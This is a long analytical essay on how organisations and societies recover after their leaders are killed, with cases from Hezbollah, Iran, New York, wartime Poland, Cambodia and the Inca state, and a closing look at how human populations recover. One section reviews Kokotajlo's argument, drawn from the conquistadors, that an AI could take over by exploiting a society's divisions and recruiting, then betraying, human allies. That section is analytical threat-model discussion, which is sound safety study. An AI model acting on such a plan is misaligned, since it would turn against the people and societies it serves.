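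Syria was the other outside source, and the evidence about it conflicts. When rebels overthrew the government of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Hezbollah lost its main route for Iranian weapons, as Qassem publicly admitted. The Belfer paper concludes that this left Hezbollah an isolated local militia that could not replenish its strategic weapons. Hezbollah's side says the group emptied Syrian depots in the confusion and restocked its anti-tank missiles to pre-war levels. Both could be true, because smugglers can move an anti-tank missile far more easily than an air-defence system. Chamseddine's sources concede that Hezbollah found air defences difficult or impossible to replace.

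### The rebuilt Hezbollah at war

On 28 February 2026, the day Khamenei died, fighters in southern Lebanon received a written order to resume rocket fire on 2 March, and they did. Hezbollah now used motorbike couriers, handwritten notes and face-to-face meetings for sensitive messages. Its units had general guidance for various scenarios, so they needed fewer orders. The Badil reported that Israel was now choosing targets in response to the fighting instead of striking positions in advance, and took this as a sign that Israel no longer had a long list of targets. If so, Hezbollah's adaptation had reduced how much of the group the next attack could hit.

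The most admiring accounts date from the first weeks of this war, when Hezbollah was slowing the Israeli advance to a crawl, and later ones are much less favourable. The offensive left Israel in control of roughly 20% of Lebanese territory, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Hezbollah in Lebanon*, and killed more than 4,000 people. In October 2026 four security officials told Reuters that Hezbollah's command had broken down in key battles, including the battle for the town of Bint Jbeil. Hezbollah had fought in small units and rationed anti-tank rockets, which left some units isolated against remotely operated drones and vehicles. Hezbollah denies that its command broke down.

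The same reform could explain both the survival and the poor performance. Units that know little about one another reveal little under surveillance or interrogation, but they also cannot easily help one another. The Institute for the Study of War says Hezbollah's attack drone operators work in dispersed cells and so have trouble mounting large strikes or supporting ground troops.

According to the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, direct clashes fell from 34% of Hezbollah's recorded activity in October and November 2024 to 11% between March and July 2026, while the share of attacks by explosive drones rose from 6% to 24%. Prothom Alo's *হিজবুল্লাহ নিয়ে ইরানের নতুন কৌশল*, an opinion piece that quotes these figures, treats them as evidence of learning. They could equally mean that Hezbollah no longer had the strength for the kind of battle it used to fight.

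By late October 2026, after a lull since June, Hezbollah was rearming again but had not fully prepared its stockpiles or its fighters, according to Reuters' sources. Naharnet's *Hezbollah rebuilding defensive, not offensive, capabilities* (2026) quotes a Lebanese security source who called even these reports exaggerated and said the group was only fortifying its remaining defensive posts. Two years after the pagers exploded, Hezbollah had not recovered its ability to deter an Israeli invasion by threatening Israel's northern towns with rockets.

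### Iran from 28 February 2026

Iran's leaders had more warning than Hezbollah's, because Israel had fought a twelve-day war against them in June 2025. Afterwards Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, lived almost entirely in underground bunkers and moved between them often. The attackers reached him anyway, according to Giustozzi's *Managing chaos*, because he still wanted to hold proper meetings with senior colleagues now and then and did not want to put them through the indignity of the tunnels. He therefore scheduled the meeting of Saturday, 28 February, at his residence, and someone tipped off the Americans.

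The attack killed Khamenei, the chief of staff of the armed forces, the defence minister, the commander of the Guards and the head of the defence council. The Irish Times' *Khamenei is gone but Iran's system is built to endure* puts the number of key officials killed at 30. The victims had gathered in one place, so the attackers did not have to search for 30 people. The president, the head of the judiciary, the speaker of parliament and Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, all survived.

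Iran fired back on the same day, and as far as outsiders could tell, its forces never fell silent as Hezbollah's had. A doctrine called mosaic defence partly explains this. The Guards developed it in the 2000s, after American forces overran Iraq in three weeks, and gave each province a command that could fight on if it lost contact with Tehran. Giustozzi, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, reported in the first days of the war that the Guards' headquarters had given up control of the navy, the ground forces and the other branches, and that each branch was passing authority further down. Small teams left their barracks and kept changing where they met. Sources in the Guards told him that the death of their commander, Mohammad Pakpour, had made little difference.

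Giustozzi also suspected that the Guards had a hidden command, perhaps designed for this situation. Such a command would be a spare headquarters that the attackers failed to find, which is a different kind of resilience from provincial units carrying on without one. The changes in Iran's strategy suggest that some central direction survived. According to Giustozzi's sources, Iran originally planned a massive missile attack on Israel. It held back on the first day, and after Khamenei's death was confirmed, it widened the war to the Gulf states and the Strait of Hormuz. Local commanders acting separately are unlikely to have made the same changes at the same time, unless they were following a sequence written beforehand.

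Autonomy caused political problems. A week into the war, President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to the Gulf states and promised to stop attacking them unless strikes on Iran came from their territory. The Guards and other hardliners criticised him and he backed down, as Just Security's *The Entrenchment of Iran's Security State* recounts. Eran Lerman, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, argued in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *The Iranian Regime in Wartime Transformation* (2026) that Guards units in the field ignored such assurances, and that nobody left in Iran could deliver on a major deal with the United States. Iran did reach an interim deal by the summer, but it later collapsed.

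The Iranian regime was still in power nine months into the conflict. American intelligence had judged in March that it was not at risk of collapse, while Giustozzi thought chaos and state collapse were the most likely outcome once the bombing had worn the regime down.

### Named deputies, rules and new centres of power

Copies and regrowth both played a part in the two recoveries.

| What the attack removed | What was ready beforehand | What developed afterwards | Position in late 2026 |
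|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah's leader | Safieddine, killed within days, then the deputy, Qassem | Nothing new | Qassem leads, with less personal authority |
| Hezbollah's military command | Emergency orders for units in the south | Small units, built with Iranian help | Command under repair again |
| Hezbollah's communications | Three networks, none safe for sensitive use | Couriers, notes and old radios | Safer but slower |
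| Iran's supreme leader | A constitutional rule for an interim council | Mojtaba Khamenei in name, a small group of officials in practice | No clear final arbiter |
| The Guards' commander | Plans for units to act alone, perhaps a hidden command | A new commander, Ahmad Vahidi | The Guards hold more power than before |

A named successor is the simplest form of redundancy, but the attacker usually knows who the successor is. Israel killed Safieddine within about a week of killing Nasrallah, and Hezbollah had to turn to a second deputy it had in reserve. Larijani, whom Lerman calls Iran's effective leader after Khamenei, died in an air strike two and a half weeks into the war.

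Rules are harder to remove. Article 111 of Iran's constitution hands the supreme leader's duties to a temporary council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a jurist from the Guardian Council, the body that vets laws and candidates. Because the article specifies offices, whoever next fills a dead member's office takes the seat. The council was at work by 1 March. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The assembly used the constitution's procedure, but the Guards, as the strongest surviving organization, decided the result. Just Security reports that they forced a quick vote and pressured the assembly's members.

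Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since. Israeli officials say he was severely wounded in the strike that killed his father, according to Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026). Iranian officials say he is staying hidden for security reasons. His website reported that he met military commanders on 31 October, and in November Pezeshkian cited his instructions to seek a negotiated end to the standoff with the United States, according to Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*. He issued another written message on 26 November. But whatever his health, precautions against assassination also make it hard for a leader to lead. Pezeshkian has spoken of difficulties in communicating with him, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*.

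Others have taken over much of the work. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* names six men from the 13-member Supreme National Security Council who make the biggest decisions together: Pezeshkian, Vahidi, the council's new secretary Mohsen Rezaei, the speaker of parliament Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, the chief of staff Ali Abdollahi and the foreign minister Abbas Araghchi. In Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?*, the German Islamic studies scholar Reinhard Schulze also lists six, but he replaces Pezeshkian and Araghchi with the head of the judiciary and a former intelligence chief, Hossein Taeb. He stresses that he is describing informal power, not an official body. An attacker planning another decapitation would be similarly unsure whom to hit.

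Rezaei led the Guards during the war with Iraq in the 1980s, with Vahidi as his deputy, and the council is decades old, so it would be an exaggeration to call this group a new leadership. An existing body of a different kind took over a dead man's functions, which is closer to degeneracy than to regrowth. The constitution still requires the supreme leader to confirm the council's decisions, so his name remains useful even if he contributes little else. Regrowth is easier to see in Hezbollah, where younger commanders now run a structure that did not exist in September 2024.

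### Survival and recovery

In both organizations, power moved towards the Guards. Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, considered this shift more important than Mojtaba Khamenei's succession, and cited American assessments that the regime was weaker but more hardline. Lerman goes further and argues that the Islamic Republic is no longer a system of clerical rule. Conditions in Tehran give his argument some support, since officials no longer need the approval of the supreme leader's court for many appointments and some smart restaurants serve French wine. If the attack was meant to end government by an ayatollah, it may have partly succeeded, though generals gained the power.

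Iran's economy was 10% smaller in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. By September an American blockade had cut oil exports to about 260,000 barrels a day, around one-sixth of the pre-war flow. The government nevertheless kept the electricity on after strikes on refineries and power plants. It killed thousands of protesters in January, before the war, and has carried out nearly 700 executions this year, so the absence of an uprising is weak evidence that it is popular.

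Iran kept more of its ability to contest control than Hezbollah did. It shut the Strait of Hormuz for months and set conditions for reopening it, while Hezbollah lost territory and could not force Israel to leave. Hindustan Times describes the six-man group as quicker to decide, and sometimes more flexible, than Khamenei had been. Iran had no patron to rebuild its command, and its allies had offered little when the Guards approached them before the war, so its recovery is better evidence of internal regenerative capacity than Hezbollah's. Iran, a country of some 90 million people, also has far more to rebuild from than a militia does.

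### How far each attack fell short of total

Israel's campaign against Hezbollah removed most of the top command and compromised all the main communications. But it killed or disabled only a minority of the fighters, missed much of the newer infrastructure, and barely touched the supporting population or Iran, Hezbollah's patron. The campaign was also spread over weeks, and Israel killed Shukr months before it killed Safieddine.

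The strike on Iran was faster but much narrower. In the illustrative country used in earlier calculations, with 5,000 senior officials, losing 30 would be a coverage of 0.6%. The share was far higher at the top, perhaps half or more of the military chiefs, but enough civilian leaders survived to fill the interim council the next day. Neither case gives direct evidence about an attack with 99% coverage.

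Some of the arrangements that helped in these wars would hold up better than others against an attack that reached more of the leadership. Naming deputies would fail first, as it did when Safieddine was killed. An interim council could still form if someone with the authority to fill the offices survived. Orders issued in advance don't require a surviving central command, and they kept Hezbollah's southern units fighting when they were cut off from their leaders. But those units lost about 1,200 people, and others had to rebuild the command above them.

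## How long societies took to replace lost elites and institutions

According to one Hezbollah member, Iranian officers restored the group's military command in about ten days, which was possible because they already knew how to run one. Replacing a country's doctors takes longer, since each new doctor needs years of teaching from an older one. In four cases from the last five centuries, replacing what an attack had removed took between three days and several decades. The cases also differ in whether the attacker stayed to suppress replacements, which in the birth-death model can matter more than the first strike.

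### New York in September 2001

New York City coordinated its emergency response from an operations centre on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, beside the twin towers. In a crisis, officials from the police, fire, health and transport departments met there and shared maps, telephones and computers. They evacuated the centre on the morning of 11 September 2001, and the burning building collapsed that afternoon. The city had no second centre of that size ready to use.

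A substitute centre was soon operating on Pier 92, a passenger-ship terminal on the Hudson River. According to the Center for Technology in Government's *WTC symposium*, one city official led the development of both this centre and one for victims' families within 72 hours of the attack. The claim comes from a speech introducing that official, who surely had a great deal of help.

Hunter College had helped make the city's digital base map and had kept a copy, so mapping staff did not have to start again. The fire department had lost 343 members, including its highest-ranking uniformed officer. Five days after the attack, it filled gaps by promoting 168 people from the ranks below, where they had been learning parts of the job for years.

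The pier was available as a substitute by luck, because the city had booked it for an exercise on 12 September in which staff would practise handing out medicine after a biological attack. People still had to improvise to turn the hall into an operations centre, bringing in telephone lines and computers and deciding who would sit where. The disaster researchers Kendra and Wachtendorf (2003) point out in *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* that the attack destroyed the facility but not the organization. The officials knew their own roles and one another. They could draw on the resources of the city, its neighbours and the federal government in place of spare staff, equipment and space.

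The city recovered quickly from very low coverage. Nearly all of its officials were alive, and the attackers had died in the attack, so they could not strike the pier. A permanent headquarters took much longer, opening in Brooklyn in 2006.

### Poland under two occupations

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939 and the Soviet Union followed on 17 September. Both then tried to remove the people who might lead the country. According to *The Destruction of the Polish Elite* (2009), an exhibition catalogue from Poland's state-run Institute of National Remembrance, German planners had listed 80,000 Poles for elimination before the war, including political activists, teachers, priests and judges. German police units and local militias killed about 50,000 people in this "political cleansing". In April and May 1940 the Germans sent more than 20,000 others to concentration camps, and Operation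 AB, which began that spring, killed more than 3,500 leading political and civic figures. In the Soviet zone, the authorities arrested more than 100,000 people and deported more than 300,000. They also murdered almost 22,000 army officers, policemen and political prisoners in the Katyn massacre.

The Germans also targeted universities. In November 1939 German police summoned the academics of Kraków to a lecture and arrested more than 180 people, and in July 1941 they shot about two dozen professors in Lwów. The figures do not show what share of the Polish elite was killed, because some of the 50,000 dead were probably not on the lists, and the lists could not have named everyone capable of running a school or a resistance cell.

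The Polish government replaced itself within two weeks in 1939. Its president fled on 17 September to Romania, where the authorities interned him, but the constitution allowed him to name a successor. By 30 September a new president and prime minister were in office in Paris. In Warsaw, a general founded an underground army on 27 September, the day before the city surrendered. He had orders from the commander-in-chief, and he had the example of the secret government that Poles ran during their revolt against Russia in the 1860s.

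The rest of the underground state took longer. The political parties formed a joint committee in February 1940, and in April ministers in exile approved a system of secret courts. In December, about fifteen months after the invasion, the exiled government appointed a delegate to run the civilian administration. By early 1944 the delegate's office had some 15,000 employees in departments that mostly copied the pre-war ministries. The underground army, by then called the Home Army, had hundreds of thousands of members at its height.

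The Germans kept removing the leaders of the Polish Underground State. They arrested the exiled government's second delegate in February 1943 and the commander of the Home Army in June, and each time another man took over. The government could approve new appointments from London, where the Gestapo could not reach it, as long as radio operators and couriers kept it in contact with the underground.

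Teachers organized even faster than officials. The Institute of National Remembrance's *Establishment of the Secret Teaching Organization* dates the founding to 26 October 1939, less than a month after Warsaw fell. The founders came from the existing teachers' union, so they already knew whom to ask. Across the whole effort, the Canadian Teachers' Federation gives estimates of about 11,500 teachers for 110,000 elementary pupils and 9,000 for 83,800 secondary pupils. Some 27,800 young people finished secondary school in secret during the war.

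Suppression limited secret teaching in some regions. In Pomerania, which Germany had annexed, any activity promoting Polish culture carried the death penalty. The Institute of National Remembrance's *An overview of clandestine education* counts only 63 secret teachers and 827 pupils there in the first school year. In the General Government, the part of Poland that Germany occupied without annexing, Polish primary and vocational schools stayed open under supervision. They gave teachers a salary, a building and an excuse for being there, so teachers could hold secret lessons alongside the permitted ones. Pomerania also had far fewer people, so comparing its numbers with the General Government's does not measure the effect of suppression precisely.

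The secret classes also kept professions alive. According to *Medical studies under the Nazi German occupation of Poland*, Poland had about 2,000 medical students in 1945, all of whom had started during the war. Some had attended a Warsaw school that taught permitted courses alongside secret ones, and others a medical faculty that worked entirely in secret. After the liberation, students could enrol directly in the final years of a medical degree. The Germans had closed the universities, but enough professors had survived to go on teaching.

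None of this restored Poland's independence. In March 1945 the Soviets invited sixteen underground leaders to negotiations and arrested them, and the remaining civilian institutions had dissolved themselves by July. A Soviet-backed government took over and held power until 1989. The Institute of National Remembrance considers that the destruction of the elite continued, with varying intensity, until 1956, and asks whether it helped the communists create "new elites". An occupier who stays can fill the posts it has emptied, and the underground would not have accepted the Polish judges and ministers of 1950 as replacements for those who had been lost.

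The recovery also largely excluded Poland's Jews. The Germans killed about three million of them, roughly nine in ten, which is the closest any part of these four cases comes to a total attack on a people. Most of the survivors emigrated, and those who rebuilt Jewish institutions mostly did so in other countries. The community in Poland, which had maintained hundreds of schools, newspapers and synagogues, never regained anything like its former size.

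### Cambodia after 1979

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, took power in Cambodia in April 1975. They emptied the cities, closed the schools and killed many educated people, while many more Cambodians died of hunger, disease and overwork. Vietnamese troops drove them from the capital in January 1979. *Is enhancing the professionalism of healthcare providers critical to tackling antimicrobial resistance* reports that 45 doctors, 28 dentists, 26 pharmacists and 128 medical students had survived, and that no professor of any subject remained in the country. *Strengthening Faculty Development through Regional and Global Collaboration* gives a similar figure for doctors but adds that 20 had gone abroad, which would leave about 25 doctors for more than six million people.

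Counts for other professions are less exact. By commonly repeated estimates, about three-quarters of teachers had died or fled, and no more than a dozen trained lawyers remained. The present bar association dates only from 1995.

Cambodia's only medical school reopened in 1980. An institution can reopen with a building and a few staff, but training a doctor there now takes eight years, six of general medical education and two of clinical rotations. On that timetable, a student who began in 1980 would have qualified in 1988. The 128 surviving students could finish sooner, so they were perhaps as valuable to the recovery as the surviving doctors.

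Cambodia's new government could not wait for fully qualified staff, so it trained large numbers of less qualified health workers. Provincial health departments chose students and sent them back to their home districts after training. A manager interviewed for *Evolution of policies on human resources for health* remembered the slogan of the time as "the one with more knowledge trained the one with no knowledge". Many village clinics gained one or two people with some training, but skills were very uneven because expert teachers were scarce and each place used its own outdated curriculum. By 1993 Cambodia had 22,000 health workers in 59 categories, almost all of them unregistered, according to *A Comprehensive Framework for Human Resources for Health System Development*. Measured by headcount, the workforce had recovered strongly fourteen years after the genocide, but patients who needed surgery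 might have seen little improvement.

How long Cambodia took to replace its doctors depends on the measure. The country was already short of doctors before the Khmer Rouge, with around 500 by commonly cited figures, or about 0.7 per 10,000 people. It now has 1.1 per 10,000, so it has probably passed its old level, but the regional average is 7.7. Reaching that average in a population of 17 million would require about 11,000 more doctors. Cambodia's five medical schools produce 600 to 700 doctors a year, so this would take some seventeen years if none retired or emigrated. The figure of 1.1 may be too low. It implies about 1,900 doctors in all, which is only three years' worth of graduates, so it may be out of date or omit many who work privately.

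Psychiatry in Cambodia is a clearer example of slow regrowth. *Mental health services in Cambodia* reports that partnerships with the University of Oslo and the International Organization for Migration trained 26 psychiatrists between 1994 and 2004. By about 2020 the country had some 60, or one for every 260,000 people. Training opportunities shrank when the foreign funding ended, and by a 2012 estimate three in ten of the psychiatrists had left clinical mental health work. Even when nobody is attacking it, a profession this small can lose people to better-paid jobs almost as fast as it trains them.

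Cambodia and Poland differed most in who was left to teach. Poland in 1945 had roughly four times as many medical students per person as Cambodia in 1979. Polish professors could hide their work behind ordinary jobs and permitted schools. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge closed the schools and moved most city people to rural work camps, where being known as a teacher could be fatal. Cambodia was also much poorer, was in civil war until the 1990s and received little Western aid during the 1980s, so the loss of its teachers explains only part of the delay.

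### The Inca state, 1532 to 1572

An epidemic, probably of smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and his sons Atahualpa and Huáscar fought a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa had just won when Francisco Pizarro arrived with 168 soldiers. In November 1532, the Spanish captured him at the town of Cajamarca and killed thousands of his attendants, although his army was camped nearby.

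For the next eight months, Atahualpa was more useful to Pizarro alive than dead. His officials still obeyed his orders, including one to collect a ransom in gold and silver, and no successor could take his place while he lived. After the Spanish executed him in July 1533, the post of emperor was vacant only briefly, but the Spanish chose who filled it. They installed one of his brothers almost at once, and when that man died about three months later, they chose another brother, Manco.

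Manco turned against the Spanish after they abused him and his family. In 1536, some three and a half years after Cajamarca, he raised an army of tens of thousands and besieged Cusco, the old capital, where fewer than 200 Spaniards held out with the help of local allies. The siege failed after about ten months, partly because many of his soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant, and partly because more Spanish troops arrived. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of mountains and forest, and founded a smaller Inca state there in 1537.

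The Inca state at Vilcabamba lasted 35 years under four rulers. Spaniards killed Manco in 1544, and his young son Sayri Túpac succeeded him. Two more of Manco's sons ruled after that. Titu Cusi signed a treaty with Spain in 1566, and Túpac Amaru took over when he died in 1571. The royal family always supplied a successor, and the terrain made the state hard to attack. But Spain now controlled the empire's farms, roads and most of its people, and epidemics kept reducing the population. In 1572 a Spanish army invaded Vilcabamba, pursued Túpac Amaru for months, and executed him in Cusco.

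The Incas' rule of succession helped them at first and may have limited them later. People would follow a son of Manco with little argument, but heirs could come only from his small family, and the Spanish knew who they were. The family's claim outlasted its rule. In 1780 a man who said he was descended from Túpac Amaru took his name and led one of the largest revolts in the history of Spanish America before the Spanish defeated him too.

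### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Some writers on AI see these conquests as a warning. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020), a researcher who forecasts the development of AI, disputes the view that an AI could take over the world only if it were more powerful than everyone else combined. The Spanish won in Mexico and Peru despite being vastly outnumbered, and he attributes this to a modest advantage in technology and a larger one in strategy and diplomacy. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal at about the same time.

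Critics objected that disease was responsible for much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox in the Aztec capital killed many soldiers and commanders before Cortés's final assault, and an epidemic in Peru had helped start the civil war. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no such help. Critics answered that Afonso took trading ports, not whole civilizations, so he is a weak substitute for the American cases. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about Mexico and Peru, because nobody can observe how Cortés or Pizarro would have fared against a healthy and united empire.

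By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault, so the Spanish made up around 1% of the attacking side. The conquest is therefore poor evidence that a tiny force can defeat an empire by itself, but much better evidence that a newcomer can exploit a society's divisions, win with the help of local allies, and then betray them, as the Spanish did. An AI system that could persuade or pay people to work for it might not need much power of its own at the start.

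Kokotajlo cautioned that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read more history and that his overall opinion had not changed.

The conquests are also a poor model of a total attack, because the Spanish wanted the population alive to work the land and the mines. Pizarro struck the top of the Inca hierarchy and used what remained. The Incas, like the Aztecs, lost their state but survived as a people.

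### Days, months and decades

| Case | What the attack removed | What it regrew from | Did the attacker stay? | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | An operations centre and hundreds of firefighters | Surviving staff, with outside help | No | Three days for a substitute, five years for a permanent centre |
| Poland | The government and tens of thousands of leaders and professionals | Exiled officials, surviving officers and teachers | Yes | Two weeks for a government in exile, seven to fifteen months for courts and administration, 50 years for independence |
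| Cambodia | Most doctors and all resident professors | About 25 doctors, 128 students and foreign teachers | No, though a civil war followed | A year to reopen the medical school, decades to restore the profession |
| Inca state | The emperor, then the capital | The royal family and one remote region | Yes | Three and a half years to a revolt, about five to a new state, never for the empire |

Across these cases, people filled vacant posts in days or weeks, built organizations in months or a few years, and rebuilt trained professions over decades. The difference may come from what each task requires. If someone who can do the job is still alive, filling a post only requires choosing them. To build an organization, people also have to find and trust one another, which is slow when a stranger may be an informer. Rebuilding a profession requires fully training every new member, which takes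 teachers who are already trained themselves.

An attacker who understood this would concentrate on professors and their senior students. Killing them could set a profession back by a generation, while killing a minister might gain the attacker only a week, because the deputy takes over. The damage would also be slow to appear, since a hospital that keeps its doctors but loses its medical school works normally for years, much as the irradiated flatworms kept most of their tissue for weeks.

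Four chosen cases cannot establish these times as a general rule. The type of loss varied with the size of the disaster, so part of the gap between three days and several decades comes from comparing one city centre with a devastated country. The selection also favours societies that left survivors and records. The cases cannot separate the effect of an occupier who stayed from the effects of other factors. Poland and the Inca state both rebuilt institutions under pressure and lost their independence, but the Incas faced new diseases, and Poland lay between two much larger powers. At most, the cases show that such recoveries are possible and that rebuilding an institution does not guarantee control of the country.

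Like Hezbollah, three of these societies had outside help, which is probably the biggest obstacle to applying their recovery times to a worldwide attack. New York had the rest of the United States, and the Polish underground had a government in London. Cambodia reopened its medical school with Vietnamese lecturers, and Norwegians trained its first new psychiatrists. Without that help, Cambodia would have had to start again from 25 doctors and 128 students, and some of its medical specialties might not have returned.

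## Which kind of resilience humanity mostly has

Cambodia had foreign teachers to help it recover, but after a worldwide attack the survivors would have to rely on what they had among themselves. That differs greatly from one layer of society to another. There are about eight billion people and 193 UN member states, but only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced computer chips.

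### People

People are the layer with the most copies, and they live in almost every climate. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all these environments and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce. He cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. This offers little comfort about a deliberate attacker, which, unlike a natural hazard, could search for survivors.

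People also produce their own replacements. Raising a child takes about twenty years, food, water and adult care, but no factory. Most people now get their food through industrial farming and long-distance transport, which are shared inputs, but a large minority could manage without them. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers. She expects that even if half the world's people died and modern infrastructure failed, more than 50 million would have the knowledge and resources to keep feeding themselves. One reader called the 50 million figure far too low, because pre-industrial European farming supported dense populations with mostly local supplies.

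### How few people could start again

Estimates of the smallest viable population range from a few dozen to tens of thousands, mainly because researchers asked different questions. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* reports that 22 people were enough in a simulated Mars settlement, but the settlement only had to keep at least ten members for 28 years, about one generation. For a starship voyage lasting many generations, *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018) gives a minimum of 98 people, who would have to plan their matings to avoid inbreeding. Moore's earlier simulation, which gave couples a shorter period in which to have children, put the minimum at 150 to 180. Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 to preserve as much genetic diversity as possible.

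*World ships* (2020), which compares seven such estimates, notes that planners could choose a healthy founding group for a starship from the whole population of the Earth. The survivors of an attack would be whoever was left, perhaps with too few women of childbearing age. But inbreeding harms a population slowly and doesn't always end it. In a model of Neanderthal groups described in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, inbreeding as harmful as it is in modern humans put only groups that started with 50 members at risk, while groups of 100 or more survived.

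Some human populations have recovered from very low numbers. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) analyses census records of the 238 indigenous societies in Brazil that have had contact with outsiders. Disease and violence reduced these societies to a median low of 108 people, and at least three recovered from single digits. About 85% of the societies then grew, most at 3% to 4% a year, among the fastest rates on record for any human population. In the paper's simulations, which left out inbreeding, the chance of dying out within a century fell from 98% for a group of two to almost nothing for groups above 500.

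The figure of 108 is the typical lowest population among groups that survived to be counted, so it isn't a safe minimum. About three-quarters of the societies known in Brazil when Europeans arrived no longer exist. Part of the later growth also came from immigration and from small groups merging, both of which would require other survivors within reach.

Animals give a broader sample, which includes populations that died out. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates?*, traced every bird and mammal species known to have had fewer than 50 wild members at some point since 1950. Of the 51 species that received direct help, such as predator control, extra food or captive breeding, 31 recovered to at least 100 and six died out. Of the 90 that received no direct help, two recovered and 33 died out. Conservationists may have chosen species they thought they could save, so the help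 probably explains only part of this gap. Still, very small populations seem able to recover if somebody removes whatever was killing them, and seldom recover if nobody does. Such help brought the Mauritius kestrel back from four wild birds. Human survivors would have to provide this help themselves, but they can build shelters and drive off predators.

### Whether the survivors would recover

Rodriguez's main argument is that if survivors are split into many separate groups, the groups are unlikely to all die out. Suppose 800,000 people survive in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is $0.99^{800}$, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it rises to 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too high for groups of that size. Her best guess is that extinction becomes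 more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

This is the formula for redundant copies again, and it also assumes that the groups' fates are independent. If the 800 groups also shared a 5% chance of some event that killed them all, the risk of extinction would be about 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlated fates would make her figures too low, but she expects little correlation because scattered groups without transport would rarely share a drought or an epidemic. That reasoning is good for the aftermath of a nuclear war, but it doesn't cover an attacker that remains active everywhere, and her estimates assume there is none.

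Her conclusions also rest on modest research, as she says. She spent about an hour on whether scattered survivors could find one another, and calls the whole work a first step. One reader thought extinction with present weapons even less likely than she did, and expected most of the danger to come from future wars with much larger arsenals, including robots that hunt survivors in their bunkers. Another was more pessimistic, fearing that cooperation might break down in groups larger than about 100 and that starving people would eat the wild plants and animals that hunter-gatherers depend on.

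Survivors of a collapse would still have to rebuild. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Florian Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialize. Survivors who kept seeds, livestock and the knowledge of farming would skip the first stage, which on his figures leaves about 3,000 years. Books and abandoned machines might shorten the rest considerably. Haydn Belfield also discusses recovery in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*.

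Jehn is least sure about the last stage. Complex agricultural societies arose independently in several parts of the world, while the Industrial Revolution arguably happened once, in Britain, and spread from there. People have since used up much of the coal and metal ore that was easy to reach. The essay *Irrecoverable collapse* raises the same worry about fuel and mentions charcoal as a possible substitute, without claiming it would work. Metal is probably the smaller problem, because much of it is already above ground in cars, rails and buildings.

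Another objection is that populations may not grow back at all. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, show that the fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster and further than most people realise. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 29% smaller than the one before, so a population of 820,000 survivors that kept to that rate would fall to about 28,000 after ten generations. The centuries-long recovery times calculated earlier assumed growth of 1% or 2% a year, but at this fertility rate the population would never recover.

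The objection is stronger against a world that stays rich than against one that has collapsed. Women in small-scale societies have an average of 5.8 children, according to the figures Hamilton and colleagues use, and survivors without pensions, contraceptives or city careers might well go back to large families. Many of their children would die young. Their numbers would probably still grow, but nobody has observed a modern population in this situation.

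### Skills

There are fewer copies of a skill than there are people, and the number varies enormously. Hundreds of millions of people can grow a crop, whereas Cambodia had about 60 psychiatrists around 2020. A skill's usefulness also depends on place. Rodriguez gives the example of the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped men became stranded in the Arctic in the 1840s. They slowly died because they didn't know how to hunt there, though the Inuit lived comfortably in the same area. Strong, intelligent survivors can likewise starve near food they don't recognise.

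Written instructions preserve only part of a skill. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of tacit knowledge, which people learn by practising alongside others and cannot fully write down. The nuclear weapons designers they interviewed used equations and computer programs, but also relied on judgement because the programs left out some of what happens in an explosion. New designers acquired this judgement over years of work with older ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped designing weapons, the skill would die with them, and humanity would in a real sense have "uninvented" the bomb.

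As evidence, MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that countries building their first bomb after 1945 were not much faster than the wartime American project, even though they knew a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union had stolen a fairly detailed description of the American design, and Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project. These later programmes had other handicaps, including smaller budgets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people could reinvent the weapons, and claimed only that it would take real effort and time.

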